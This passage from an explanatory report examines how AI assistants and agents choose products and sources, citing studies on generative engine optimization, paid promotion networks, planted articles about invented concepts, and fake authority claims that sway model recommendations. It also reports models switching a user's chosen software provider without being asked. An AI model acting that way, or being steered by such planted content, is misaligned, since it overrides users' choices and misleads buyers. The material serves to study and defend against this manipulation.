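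Amplification is most likely when nobody can easily check the answer and the user wants a single name. Backup advice meets both conditions, since the raters haven't tried the products and the buyer asks which one is best. An assistant that reasons before it answers may amplify less. Nobody appears to have measured the effect for product recommendations with a known mix of vendor and independent text, so 84/16 and 97/3 illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates for any assistant on the market.

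## What live web search brings into the answer

Retrieval can put a page that a vendor published this morning into an answer the same day, even though the page can't be in any current assistant's training data. It can also bring in an independent test published after training ended. Several rounds of selection determine whether the backup buyer's answer relies on the vendor's page or on the test, and the buyer sees only the outcome.

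### From question to citation

An assistant with web access first decides whether to search. If it does, it usually rewrites the buyer's question as search queries, perhaps "best backup software small business 2026". An index returns matching pages, ranking software sorts them, and the model reads text from those near the top. It then writes an answer and cites some of what it read.

Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a survey of 45 studies, writes the chance that an answer cites a given page as a product:

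P(cited) = P(search) × P(retrieved | search) × P(cited | retrieved)

In one study of a small set of Swiss queries, ChatGPT searched the web in 42.2% of runs. Suppose half of those searches retrieve a vendor's page and the model cites it in 60% of those cases. The model would then cite the page in about 13% of all answers (0.422 × 0.5 × 0.6). A marketing firm that counted only the cases where the model retrieved the page would report 60%.

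Even search products from the same company use very different sources. For *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026), Grossman, Smith and colleagues sent 11,500 queries to Google Search, Google's AI Overviews and Gemini 2.5 Flash in December 2025. On product questions such as "What is the best star lamp projector for a small room?", Google Search and AI Overviews shared on average only 12% of their combined sources. Low overlap alone doesn't make either list worse, since ordinary Google and Bing results also overlap little. The products also differed in how often their top source came from one of the 1,000 most popular websites, which happened for 52.7% of queries in Google Search, 40.0% in AI Overviews and 32.6% in Gemini. Both AI products used government and educational institutions less than Google Search did. These figures don't show whether the less popular sites belong to honest specialists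 or to vendors.

Publishers' decisions remove some independent sources from AI answers. Gemini never cited 21 popular publishers that appeared regularly in the other two products, and all of them refuse Gemini the use of their content by blocking Google-Extended. One of the 21 was Consumer Reports, which tests products. Sites that block Google-Extended also appeared less often in AI Overviews. Google states that the block has no effect there, and Grossman and colleagues could not explain the difference.

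The company running the assistant can be an interested party too. In March 2026, Liu, Hong and colleagues put 120 questions to ten AI search services (*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, 2026). Wenxin, the assistant of the Chinese search company Baidu, took 24.4% of its citations from sites that Baidu owns, 13.7 times the share those sites had on the other services. Doubao, from TikTok's parent company ByteDance, took 25.9% from ByteDance's sites, 13.5 times their share elsewhere.

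### Why vendors' pages fit the question

People ask which backup software is best for a small firm, and vendors publish pages with almost exactly that title. An independent laboratory is more likely to call its report "Restore performance of nine products, second quarter". According to Martinez, in an experiment with 252,000 trials on six models, the source a model cited first depended most on how closely a page matched the question and how high it ranked among the retrieved documents. Recent dates and explicit prices also helped, and a vendor knows its own prices and can change a page's date at any time. Formatting alone had little effect.

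Paid writers have learned to match buyers' questions. *GEOHUNTER* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined a network of accounts that publishes promotional articles on Chinese content platforms. The network's most common format is the listicle, an article that ranks or recommends several products. Of 28,317 listicle titles from 2026, 63% included a "top ten" or similar ranking, 51% included the year, and 16% named a type of buyer or a condition such as fatty liver. In 2021, only 11% included the year.

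The search consultant Lily Ray, in *Why Calling Yourself the Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win*, argues that few companies used to publish pages on which brand was best, because they were uncomfortable showing human readers openly biased content. Once marketers noticed that AI services used such pages, thousands of companies began to write them. Ray's own data included 184 pages, from 146 brands, in which a software vendor ranked its own product, usually first. Most of the growth came in 2025.

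### Lists that rank their own publisher

The most quoted count of these lists comes from Peec AI, a company that sells software for tracking brands in AI answers. Wells (2026), in *Self-promotional listicles analysis*, tracked a fixed set of software questions on six services from December 2025 to February 2026. Every week he took the 1,000 listicles that each service had retrieved most often, for a total of 232,000 citations of 13,000 listicles. About 11% of the citations went to lists that recommended the publisher's own product. The average was 10.4% for Perplexity, 10.3% for Google's AI Mode and 3.6% for ChatGPT, and the rates showed no lasting decline over the twelve weeks.

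Wells presents the 11% as a share of all citations in AI search. Since he sampled only listicles, it seems to be a share of citations to listicles, and the share of all citations must be smaller. If listicles received half of all citations, that share would be between 5% and 6%. His software also checked only whether the publisher's name appeared among the recommended products, so it would have counted a vendor that ranked itself third. He chose software reviews because they are an unusually promotional field.

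Peec AI gains if companies worry about their place in AI answers, although Wells advises them against publishing such lists. Academic audits are a better guide where they exist, but they have mostly sorted sources by popularity or type of website. Tang and colleagues provide the closest academic figure. They asked nine assistants for recommendations in categories that the Chinese network promotes, and even among cited pages with no apparent connection to the network or its clients, 49% had listicle titles. The figure confirms that assistants rely on listicles but doesn't show how many of the lists favor their own publisher.

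A citation may do the publisher little good. Ray collected Google's AI Overviews for 100 queries about the best business software on three dates between April and June 2026. The overviews cited self-promotional lists 323 times but did not recommend the publisher in 224 of these cases (69%). For "best help desk software", Google cited a list in which the company Pylon ranks itself first. The answer recommended Zendesk, Freshdesk and Help Scout, which Pylon had listed as competitors.

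Ray concludes that Google changed how it treats these lists, and that a small brand's list can now help its rivals. The data support this only in part. All three dates fall after the suspected change, so there is no earlier rate to compare against. We also don't know how often similar brands without a list were recommended. If they were recommended 5% of the time, the 31% rate for brands with a list would be a large gain. Ray did find that the recommended brands were mostly well-known companies with far more links and mentions elsewhere online. The lists may therefore now skew answers toward the large vendors they mention instead of the small vendors that wrote them.

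### Paid placement

Generative engine optimization (GEO) is writing or placing web content so that AI systems will mention or cite it. The term covers harmless work, such as stating a price clearly, as well as covert advertising, and agencies sell both.

In March 2026, China's national consumer-rights broadcast showed a GEO service that, within days, got several major assistants to recommend a fictitious product as the best in its category. The country's internet regulator then started a campaign against the misuse of AI, and one of its bulletins described malicious GEO marketing as a form of data poisoning.

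To measure a whole operation of this kind, Tang and colleagues ordered two articles about a fictitious company from a GEO vendor and noted which accounts published them. They then searched for the other clients those accounts promoted, found more accounts promoting the same clients, and repeated the process. They counted an account as part of the network if it posted for several clients, used the same titles as other accounts, or posted about a client within a day of at least two other accounts. They found 3,755 accounts on three platforms. The 1,985 whose articles they analysed had published 466,357 apparent advertisements, nearly all for ordinary goods and services. The accounts have very few followers, with a median of nine on Bilibili, the main platform studied.

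The researchers then asked the nine assistants questions taken from the network's titles, such as which brand of liver pills is good. Network accounts had written 4.5% of the pages the assistants cited. Adding apparent copies on other websites raised the share to 7.2%, and adding every page that named the client raised it to 20%, though the 20% includes genuine coverage. The three figures were 18%, 22% and 38% for Wenxin, and 0%, 0% and 16% for ChatGPT. The ChatGPT tests used versions of GPT-4o that were long out of date.

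These shares apply only to topics the network was already targeting, so they can't be used to estimate how much of AI search in general is paid for. The rule for identifying accounts is also loose. An annotator checked 72 accounts and found that seven were ordinary, and the rule had accepted five of those seven.

Over about two years, 188 accounts published 1,185 articles naming one client, a bicycle maker. Many of the articles described a traditional hierarchy of "one king and four queens" among road-bike makers, with the client as king. Wenxin repeated the hierarchy in two of three answers. Google's AI Overviews named an established rival as king and attributed the client's title to commercial promotion.

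In a larger set of 334 answers about 14 clients with long campaigns, the assistants named the client 52% of the time and a leading brand in the same category 68% of the time. With only 14 questions, that gap could be due to chance. The number of articles a client had bought in the previous year did not predict how often the assistants named it. The category mattered much more. Clients appeared in at least 79% of answers about home storage devices and four other categories, but in at most 17% of answers about cat food, air conditioners and two others. Tang and colleagues couldn't tell why the assistants named clients more often in some categories, and some of the clients may have earned their mentions through genuine coverage.

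Public exposure changed the articles more than the business. The share of rankings among the network's Bilibili placements fell from 50% in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, while the share of titles phrased as a buyer's question rose from 14% to 22%. The number of accounts publishing each month did not fall after the broadcast.

Sellers also use communities where people expect to hear from other customers. In May 2026, the moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit forum about supplements and experimental drugs, announced a ban on new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. They said companies were using the forum to influence AI search (Koebler, 2026, *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*). The moderators were in a good position to notice the spam, but their statement doesn't show whether the spam changed any AI answers. The ban also stops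 honest users from posting what they know about these products.

### Planting an invented concept

An experiment can show more than an audit, because the researchers know exactly what they published. Liu and colleagues wrote articles on three topics: an invented concept, an opinion about a debate in technology, and an invented product. They used ordinary accounts to post each article on nine platforms that AI services often cite. The articles contained distinctive names, phrases and numbers that had never appeared in the services' answers or in web searches. Every day for a week, they asked ten AI search services about the topics.

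| Topic | Services that cited the articles | Answers citing them | Answers repeating a distinctive detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Opinion | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |

These percentages overstate the method's success because they count only services that cited an article at some point, and only from the day they first did so. Across all ten services over the whole week, 17.5% of answers cited the articles and 7.5% repeated a detail from them. DeepSeek never cited any of them. Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, cited the articles on the other two topics but not those on the concept.

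The planted opinion had to compete with everything already written about the debate. The invented product was as new to the web as the invented concept, but a question about what to buy has many other answers. This competition would explain the pattern, though Liu and colleagues point out that the topics also differed in other ways. When they repeated the experiment with ten more invented topics, including products, foods and places, nine produced a citation or repeated detail on at least one of the ten services, and the most successful did so on eight.

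Where the researchers posted mattered more than how often. In all five matched comparisons, a single article on a platform that the services often cited showed up first. On the less cited platforms, the best result took 20 articles, and 40 articles on a self-hosted WordPress site had produced nothing after a week. Of 22 often-cited platforms that the researchers tested, 15 had low or medium barriers to both opening an account and posting.

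The researchers also paid a GEO vendor $14 to promote an invented imaging technique. The vendor published 13 posts within 28 minutes of payment, and an hour later Doubao was citing one of them and repeating its made-up details. This test covered only one purchase and one service, so it can't show how often such promotion succeeds. In the main experiment, Doubao kept citing articles about the invented concept for at least four days after the researchers deleted them.

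Chatbots can also repeat made-up claims from scientific preprints, which researchers post before peer review. Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake* describes preprints about a made-up disease. The preprints contained obvious signs of a hoax, but chatbots presented the disease as real, and some scientists cited the preprints in their own work.

For the backup buyer, these results suggest that a vendor will find it hard to change the answer to "which backup product is best?" with a few posts. It would be much easier to invent a term such as "continuous recovery fabric", publish the only explanations of it, and wait for buyers to ask what it means and who offers it. Whether a model relies on such a page after retrieving it is a separate question.

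### Which claims about GEO hold up

Agencies often promise that GEO can raise visibility by up to 40%. Martinez traces this figure to the paper that introduced the term GEO. Its experiment gave GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old, five documents and measured how much of the answer drew on each, with more weight for text near the beginning. Adding quotations to a document raised its share from 19.3% to 27.2%, an increase of about 41%. The model had already received the document, so the experiment didn't test whether a search would have found it. It also didn't measure clicks or sales.

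Standard methods for rewriting pages have done poorly in later tests. In one benchmark, only three of 54 combinations of method and subject area produced a significant gain. The gains also shrank as more competitors adopted the same method, because the pages' shares of an answer always add up to 100%.

A rewrite that makes a page more likely to be cited once it is retrieved can also make it less likely to be retrieved. In a test that included the search stage, with about 171,000 documents, optimizing the body text made pages 9% less likely to reach the top 20 search results and 6% less likely to be cited. In the formula for citations, a higher P(cited | retrieved) doesn't help if P(retrieved | search) falls by more.

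In a survey that ends in July 2026, Martinez concludes that changing a page the model has already retrieved can change how the model uses it, but that no technique has shown a stable effect across services on whether they find a page. The planting experiment has since shown that placing articles on the right platforms can get them found, at least over a few days and for subjects nobody else has written about. The weak results for the opinion and the product still fit his conclusion, as does the lack of any link between spending and mentions in the Chinese network. There is even less evidence on sales.

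### Reddit's share of ChatGPT's citations

The mix of sources can also change when no vendor has done anything. Klonick and DiResta give the example of Reddit's share of ChatGPT's citations, which fell suddenly in August 2026. Outsiders could not tell a new ranking method from a spam filter or a dispute over data access.

It is also unclear whether the change made answers more or less biased. Reddit contains both complaints from customers who lost their files and posts by peptide sellers pretending to be customers, and a lower share for Reddit reduces both. The effect also depends on which websites gained the share that Reddit lost. If most of it went to vendors' comparison pages, a buyer asking about backup software would get a more commercial set of sources than the week before, but if it went to independent tests, the sources would have improved.

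Other services made different choices. In March, Reddit was the most cited site on both Google's AI search and Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI, according to Liu and colleagues. The same question could therefore bring up many customer complaints or almost none, depending on the assistant and the week.

A buyer who repeats a question and sees different links would be unlikely to notice that a decision had just removed most of a website from everyone's answers, because the sources vary so much anyway. When Grossman and colleagues sent the same queries twice at the same time, the two lists of sources shared on average 78% of their combined entries for Google Search, 66% for AI Overviews and 46% for Gemini.

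## How a model weighs vendor claims and familiar names

A search may return a vendor's comparison guide, a laboratory report and a customer's complaint, all about the same backup product. How much each page affects the answer depends on the model. To measure this, researchers give models pages that disagree, vary a page's author or wording, and record how much the answer changes.

### Official sources and repeated ones

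Schuster and colleagues gave 13 open-weight models two tables about an invented person, product or organization. The tables differed in one value, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose between the two values. The researchers first named no sources, then attributed each table to an invented source. If a model gives a value a 50% probability without sources, and 60% when that value comes from a government agency and the other from a private person, its preference for the agency is 10 percentage points. The researchers ran every test with the tables in both orders, because models often favor whichever option comes first.

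All the models favored a table with a named source over one without. Government agencies generally had the most influence, followed by newspapers, then private individuals and social media accounts. Newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers had more influence than smaller ones.

Repetition could reverse this order. When two social media accounts each supplied a copy of the same table, every model switched from the government agency's value to theirs. A second source can be a good reason to change an answer, so the researchers separated the number of sources from the number of copies. The models kept the agency's value when both accounts were named above a single table, but they switched when one account supplied the same table twice, although the second copy added no new evidence. The average shift was 34 points for two accounts with a table each, 30 points for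 one account repeating itself, and only 6 points for two accounts sharing a table.

The researchers then told the models to assess the credibility of each source, and added that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." This weakened the effect of repetition but usually didn't restore the original order of sources. Extra training worked better. The researchers trained a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to give the same answer with and without the repeated table, and also instructed it to consider credibility. Together, these reduced the effect of repetition from 33 points to 7 when the model chose between government and social media sources.

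In the backup example, removing duplicates left fourteen pages about one vendor's test. If a search returns four of them and one laboratory report, the vendor's figure has an advantage because it is repeated. But the experiment's results may not apply to these pages, since it repeated tables word for word and partner firms paraphrase. The experiment's invented sources also included no companies, so we don't know whether a model would rank a vendor nearer to a newspaper or to a stranger on social media.

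### Told to ignore a source

In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) made the task easier by telling models to disregard untrustworthy sources. They generated documents about invented agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of various publications, and labeled each with a web address. The results depended heavily on whether the model also had a better source.

In one task, the only document containing the answer was an unreliable one, such as fan fiction that mentioned an agency's budget. The model should have replied that it didn't know. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o4-mini and o3 repeated the unreliable answer at least 95% of the time. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did so between 37% and 71% of the time, depending on the type of source.

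The models did much better when an encyclopedia or a reputable newspaper contradicted the unreliable document. The error rate of o3 was 8% or lower for eleven of the twelve pairs of sources, and 28% for the other. Llama 3.3 70B, which does not reason before answering, had error rates between 18% and 46%.

The models did worse again when they summarized two documents with different facts. Depending on the pair, between 41% and 87% of o3's summaries included material from the less reliable document. Gemini wrote in its reasoning that fan fiction was not a factual source, then included the story's "Climate Resilience Grant Program" in its summary. All the models could identify the more trustworthy sources when asked directly, but they didn't consistently apply that judgment when writing.

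A selective whitepaper is most like the summary task. The vendor's claim of a forty-minute restore doesn't contradict an independent test on older hardware, so there is no conflict to alert the model to a problem. For an obscure product, the vendor's page may be the only source, and most of the models failed almost every time in that situation.

These models are now old, and the test included no vendors. Later experiments with newer models give little reason to think the problem has gone away. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, up to GPT-5, on questions with numerical answers. Each model answered once, then again after being told that a real news site had given a particular figure. The models changed their answers by almost the same amount for reliable and unreliable sites. A site's popularity affected the answers about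 twice as much as its reliability, though both effects were small. Newer and larger models were better at accepting figures closer to the truth, but not at favoring reliable sites.

This is compatible with the preference for government agencies over strangers. A model may tell broad types of source apart but not two sources of the same type. A backup buyer needs the finer distinction, because an independent review site and a vendor's imitation of one can look much the same.

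Even an explicit statement of reliability may not help. In an experiment from *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), two reasoning models answered multiple-choice questions with four options and received a hint from a "predictor". The prompt gave the probability r that the predictor was right, and explained that it otherwise chose one of the three wrong options at random. By Bayes' rule, the hint should multiply the odds of the suggested answer by

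r / [(1 − r)/3].

At r = 25% this equals 1, so the hint should change nothing. At r = 0 it equals 0, so the model should rule out the suggested answer. Yet both models moved substantially towards the suggested answer in both cases. They also moved further for a predictor that was right 1% of the time than for one that was right 5%.

### Numbers that look like evidence

A whitepaper usually supports its claims with measurements. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested whether models check such numbers, using six models that included GPT-5.4 and three Claude 4.5 models. Each model read a workplace chat in which four sources estimated a quantity, such as the share of customers a company keeps, and then gave its own estimate. The researchers measured its reliance on a source that disagreed with the others as

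(ŷ − c) / (a − c)

where ŷ is the model's estimate, a is the dissenting figure and c is the average of the others. A score of 0 means that the model followed the others, and 1 means that it followed the dissenter.

In one chat, the others put customer retention at about 82% and an analyst put it at 49%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimated 52% to 55%. Using the midpoint of that range, its score is (53.5 − 82) / (49 − 82) ≈ 0.86. The analyst reported a 95% confidence interval from 48.97% to 49.03%, but the study's sample of 2,400 customers would give an interval about four percentage points wide, so the analyst's figures were impossible. Sonnet flagged the interval as suspicious in its reasoning but still gave the analyst "significant weight". When asked for a statistical review of the claim on its own, GPT-5.4 and all three Claude models identified this flaw every time.

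Across all six models, adding impossible statistics to a plausible description of the method increased a source's influence about 74% as much as adding valid ones did. Technical jargon from the wrong field had almost no effect, so the models weren't completely uncritical. When Pradhan and Goley gave them a checklist that named the exact errors to look for, some models relied less on the impossible statistics, but they also relied less on valid ones, usually by a smaller amount.

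A vendor can benefit from this without inventing anything. The forty-minute restore is a precise, true measurement with a believable method behind it. If models give weight to such a figure without checking whether it is possible, they are unlikely to check for slower runs that the vendor left out.

### Brands the model already knows

A product page also carries a brand name, which the model may know from training. Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, measured how much this matters in the Italian market. They asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar 80 questions about insurance, travel, sport, and fashion and beauty. They asked each question with and without web search, and with and without a description of the buyer, ten times each. This produced 19,200 answers that mentioned 1,176 brands often enough to analyze. They measured a brand's popularity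 by the number of Google searches for its name in Italy.

The services mentioned or cited brands in the most popular fifth 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand. This probably understates the gap across the whole market, because the average leaves out brands that no service mentioned at least five times.

Web search made no measurable difference to this tilt. A brand that people googled ten times as often as another appeared in 0.87 more answers out of 100 with search off and 0.89 more with search on. The 95% interval for the difference between these two figures runs from −0.03 to 0.07.

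One reason may be that the model's memory influences the search itself. For travel questions, GPT-5.5's first search, written before it had read any pages, included 45% of the mentioned brands from the most popular fifth and 7% of those from the least popular fifth. For insurance, the figures were only 8% and 1%, so this can't be the whole explanation. Famous brands also have more pages for a search to find. And Gemini searched the web in only 44% of the cases where it could, so searching would leave many of its answers unchanged.

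Describing the buyer slightly reduced the tilt toward popular products. Without a description, a product ten times as popular as another got 0.98 more mentions per 100 answers. With three sentences about the buyer's life, experience and attitude to price, the difference fell to between 0.80 and 0.89, depending on the description. Someone who tells an assistant that they have five employees, two terabytes of data and very little money might hear about slightly less famous backup products.

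An audit can't separate the effect of a brand's name from that of its products' quality, so Monaco and colleagues also ran an experiment. Four models each ranked five real product pages for 24 of the questions, without searching. The researchers changed only the names on one page, varied the order of the pages, and collected 38,400 rankings. The page's average rank fell from 3.21 with its real brand and product names to 3.65 with invented ones, equivalent to dropping one place in 44 of every 100 rankings. The brand name accounted for 0.30 of the 0.44-place drop and the product name for 0.14.

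When models rank pages with equal content, whether they recognize the brand seems to matter more than how famous it is. A little-known real brand ranked 0.19 places above the invented one when both sold the same invented product. A much better-known brand ranked only another 0.05 places higher, which could be due to chance. The steady advantage of popular brands in the 19,200 answers probably comes mostly from other steps, such as recalling brand names, writing the search, and finding pages.

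### Whether a known name is a fair signal

A familiar brand may deserve its advantage. Monaco and colleagues acknowledge that established brands often have better quality control and more satisfied customers. A careful human adviser would also hesitate to trust a firm's only copy of its accounts to an unknown company. The invented brands were unknown by design, so ranking them 0.44 places lower could be sensible caution.

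In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) found that a real brand's name worked mainly as a tiebreaker when models recommended skincare products. They asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash to compare one real brand with invented ones. When the products differed in ratings, price and number of reviews, those differences explained 82.4% of the variation in rankings, while the brand explained 1.2%. When an invented brand had clearly better figures, the models chose the real one less than 5% of the time.

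When ten products had identical specifications, however, the models chose the real brand in all 670 trials. An assistant that behaved this way would send no customers to a new vendor with an equally good product, and so would bring it no reviews to make its name familiar.

In one study of programming, models' favorites were not the brands customers prefer, contrary to another of the argument's assumptions. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Hand*, asked seven models from 2024 to write programs for 30 kinds of task that need outside software or services, such as speech recognition. They measured concentration with the Gini index, which is 0 if a model uses all providers equally and approaches 1 if it uses only one of many. The median was 0.80. For cloud hosting, more than 30% of the programs used Amazon, which had 32% of the market, but only 2% used Microsoft Azure, which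 had 23%.

Market share doesn't measure quality either, and the prompts asked for open-source services, which may have counted against Azure. Still, a gap between 2% and 23% is hard to explain if the models' choices reflect what experienced customers buy. It would make more sense if they reflect how often each service appears in public code, or how developers selected that code for training. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash also chose Google's services most often in 8 of the 15 kinds of task that Google, Amazon and Microsoft all support.

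The models sometimes replaced a service the user had already chosen. Zhang and colleagues asked them to debug, translate or otherwise change existing programs, and in 2% of about 571,000 responses the models switched to another provider without being asked. Google was the most common replacement. Telling the model to keep the original service made the switches much less frequent but did not eliminate them.

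A familiar name is a fair signal of quality in backup software to the extent that well-known products restore data more reliably. None of these studies measured how well the recommended products work, so their results don't show how much of the advantage of well-known products is deserved.

### Rewording a page and adding claims

A vendor that can't make its name famous can still rewrite its page, but doing so barely improved the page's rank in tests by Monaco and colleagues. They tried three rewrites that kept every fact. One put the most important information first and added headings and lists, one made the text more fluent, and one made the tone more authoritative. The average gain was 0.02 places, and the 95% interval excludes gains above 0.05.

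Chu and Hou found a far larger effect from marketing language. They gave a known brand a neutral description and an invented brand the same specifications plus persuasive copy. Without the copy, the invented brand won about 4% of the time. Claims of authority, such as a made-up clinical trial, raised this to 73%, and social proof, such as user testimonials, raised it to 51%. Pressure to buy quickly and similar sales tactics raised it to only 10% to 13%. They estimated that a claim of authority had the same effect as an extra 0.17 stars in the product's rating.

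Monaco and colleagues rewrote real pages in an authoritative tone, which only made the existing facts sound more confident. Chu and Hou added a made-up trial with 120 participants, a new fact that would be a good reason to choose the product if it were true. The real pages also differed from one another in many ways, so a change of tone had little chance to decide the ranking. Chu and Hou's products were otherwise identical, so even a small difference was enough to decide the choice. They estimate that an advantage of 0.075 stars would let an unknown brand beat the known one half the time.

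The vendor's whitepaper falls between the cases these experiments tested, because it adds a new fact that is true but selective. Such a fact would probably help the vendor more than a change of tone, especially if the pages on rival products contain no comparable measurements, but neither study tested this kind of claim.

False claims can also outweigh a real difference between products. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, gave models shopping requests with one product that met every requirement and others that each missed one requirement. They then added a false claim of high sales to one of the inferior products. Four models, including Gemini 3 Pro, chose the right product roughly 19 to 25 percentage points less often. Adding a warning about bias to the prompt reduced GPT-4o's drop from 19.5 points to 8.5.

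A bigger difference in quality between the options gave better protection. In a version about job applicants, GPT-4o was vulnerable when the weaker candidates lacked one of three qualifications. When they lacked two, it picked the right candidate at least 98% of the time, regardless of what the researchers added. Marketing claims are therefore most effective in close decisions, such as many choices between backup products.

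The advantage shrinks when competitors make the same claims. In Chu and Hou's ten-product test, the known brand's share of recommendations fell from 100% to 20% when one unknown brand made authority claims. When all nine unknown brands did, the known brand's share was 94%. But unknown brands that made no claims while others did received no recommendations in 1,414 trials. Each vendor therefore has a reason to make the claims, even though vendors gain almost nothing when they all do.

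### Agents that read sellers' descriptions

Sometimes no person reads the recommendation. An AI agent that needs to send an email or convert a file may look for a suitable tool in a registry, a directory where each provider describes its own tool. *Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) gave two small models, GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5.4 mini, a task and two tool listings, and recorded which tool they called.

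Combining four kinds of uncheckable praise, such as "world-class" and "popular", raised a tool's share of picks by 44 percentage points for nano and 43 for mini. A single superlative helped about as much as a verifiable specification. The order of the listings mattered even more. When the two listings were identical, both models picked the first more often, by 72 percentage points.

Praise made the models overlook numerical limits, but it never made them choose a tool that covered the wrong region or language. Nano chose a tool whose limit was too small for the task in 16% of trials without praise and 51% with it. For a 300 MB file, it chose a tool with a 5 MB limit in 50% of trials without praise and 80% with it. A purchasing agent with the same weakness might choose a "world-class" backup service with a one-terabyte limit for a ten-terabyte server.

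Wang tested several remedies. In an exploratory study of five models, a system-prompt warning that some tools were commercial partners clearly affected only Claude Sonnet 4.6, reducing its picks of the heavily promoted tool by 12 points. A "Sponsored" label reduced such picks by 26 to 34 points in four of the models, but made almost no difference to DeepSeek-V3.

Changing the format of the listing worked better for nano. Wang moved the numerical limits from the prose into separate labeled fields and tested the listing with and without the provider's praise beside them. The table shows how often nano then picked the tool that could do the job.

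| Listing | Correct picks |
|---|---|
| Prose, no praise | 84% |
| Prose, weaker tool praised | 49% |
| Fields, weaker tool praised | 75% |
| Fields, no sales text | 88% |

Nano could compare the limits reasonably well when they were written in ordinary prose, so the fields helped mainly by weakening the effect of praise. For mini, the fields alone made no measurable difference, but removing the sales text raised correct picks by 13 points. Wang recommends that registries show limits as fields, hide sales text from agents and randomize the order of listings. The main experiments covered only these two small models and pairs of tools. Wang calls the results provisional because independent raters had not finished checking that the praise contained no factual claims.

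The remedy also depends on what providers enter in the fields, and Wang did not test ways to verify their entries. A backup vendor could still enter only its fastest restore time.

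## Why shared errors do not cancel out

Suppose that backup products A and B are equally good and an assistant recommends A in 52% of its answers. A tilt of 2 percentage points makes little difference to any one buyer, but it adds up:

changed decisions = number of decisions × reliance rate × shift in the recommendation

The reliance rate is the share of users who follow the answer when it differs from what they would have chosen alone. With a million purchases, a reliance rate of one half and a shift of 2 percentage points, the result is 1,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 10,000 changed purchases. The rate of one half is an assumption, since reliance depends on the task and the user.

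The formula holds whichever product the buyers preferred beforehand. The tilt changes 20,000 answers from B to A. A buyer who wanted B and gets one of these answers has an even chance of switching to A. A buyer who already wanted A would have had an even chance of switching to B after a B answer, but now buys A. In both cases, half of the 20,000 buyers buy A instead of B.

The harm from a changed purchase depends on how the products differ. If they are equally good, money moves from one vendor to the other, but no more customers lose files than before. If A failed to restore data for 3 in 100 customers and B for 1 in 100, the 10,000 purchases changed from B to A would lead to 200 more failures.

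### Why no single user would notice

A buyer who asks once gets one name and has nothing to compare it with. To detect the tilt, someone has to repeat the question and count the answers. The number needed is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / d²

where d is the tilt and 0.25 is the variance of a choice between two equally likely products. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 represent the usual statistical standards, which are a 5% risk of calling a fair assistant tilted and an 80% chance of catching a tilted one. For d = 0.02, n is 4,900. Someone who asked once a day would need more than 13 years. A tilt of 20 points, as in a 70/30 split, takes only about 49 answers.

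A researcher with a script can collect 4,900 answers quickly. But the test assumes that the right share is 50%, and nobody knows the right share for real backup products. Comparing an assistant before and after an update avoids this problem, but detecting a change of 2 percentage points takes about 9,800 answers from each version.

The randomness that hides the tilt from one user hardly matters in the total. If a fair assistant gave a million answers, the number naming A would typically be within about 500 of 500,000. A 2-point tilt would add 20,000 answers naming A.

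### Averaging over many advisers

A cautious buyer might ask several assistants and hope that their mistakes balance out. This works well if the mistakes are independent. Suppose n advisers each estimate how long a restore will take. Their errors average zero, with a standard deviation of σ minutes, and any two advisers' errors have a correlation of ρ. The error of their average estimate then has the variance

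σ² × (1/n + (1 − 1/n) × ρ).

If σ is 10 minutes and the errors are independent, the average of 100 advisers has a standard deviation of 1 minute. If the errors correlate at 0.5, it is about 7.1 minutes. Asking 1,000 advisers would still leave it at about 7.1, because the part of the formula with ρ doesn't shrink as n grows. The average of n correlated advisers is as accurate as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, which is about two for the 100 advisers here.

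A shared bias does not shrink as more advisers are averaged. If every adviser has read the vendor's whitepaper and therefore estimates 5 minutes too low, the average is 5 minutes too low whether there are three advisers or three million. This is true even if ρ is zero, because ρ describes only how the errors vary around their average.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open-weight models to questions about quantities that people can only estimate. Averaging thirty answers from the same model typically reduced the error by 1.7%. If the answers had been independent and unbiased on each question, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%. A model's answers to a question varied randomly, but around the same wrong value.

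Across questions, errors correlated at 0.91 between answers from the same model and at 0.59 between answers from different models. At a correlation of 0.59, thirty answers are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones. All 15 models also overestimated on average, although for five of them this could be due to chance. Combining the models therefore did not reduce the bias, whereas independent biases would have shrunk by a factor of 3.87, the square root of 15.

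Three rounds of debate between the models about their answers reduced the disagreement within a team by 93% but left the shared error practically unchanged. The models were small, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The experiment also can't show why they made the same mistakes. They may have learned from similar text, or the questions may have been misleading. Errors in the answer key explain only a small part of the shared error.

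### When everyone uses the same ranking

Shared advice can make decisions worse overall even when it is more accurate than what people used before. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved this for two firms that each hire one person. Each firm ranks the candidates with its own evaluator or with an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, each choosing the highest-ranked candidate still available.

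Under two fairly mild conditions, there is always an algorithm that is more accurate than the evaluators but leaves both firms worse off when both use it than when neither does. Each firm is still better off adopting it, whatever the other does. In a small example with the same structure, one of three candidates is excellent and the other two are equally weak. An evaluator ranks the excellent candidate first 50% of the time, second 25% and last 25%. The algorithm ranks that candidate first 55% of the time, second 25% and last 20%.

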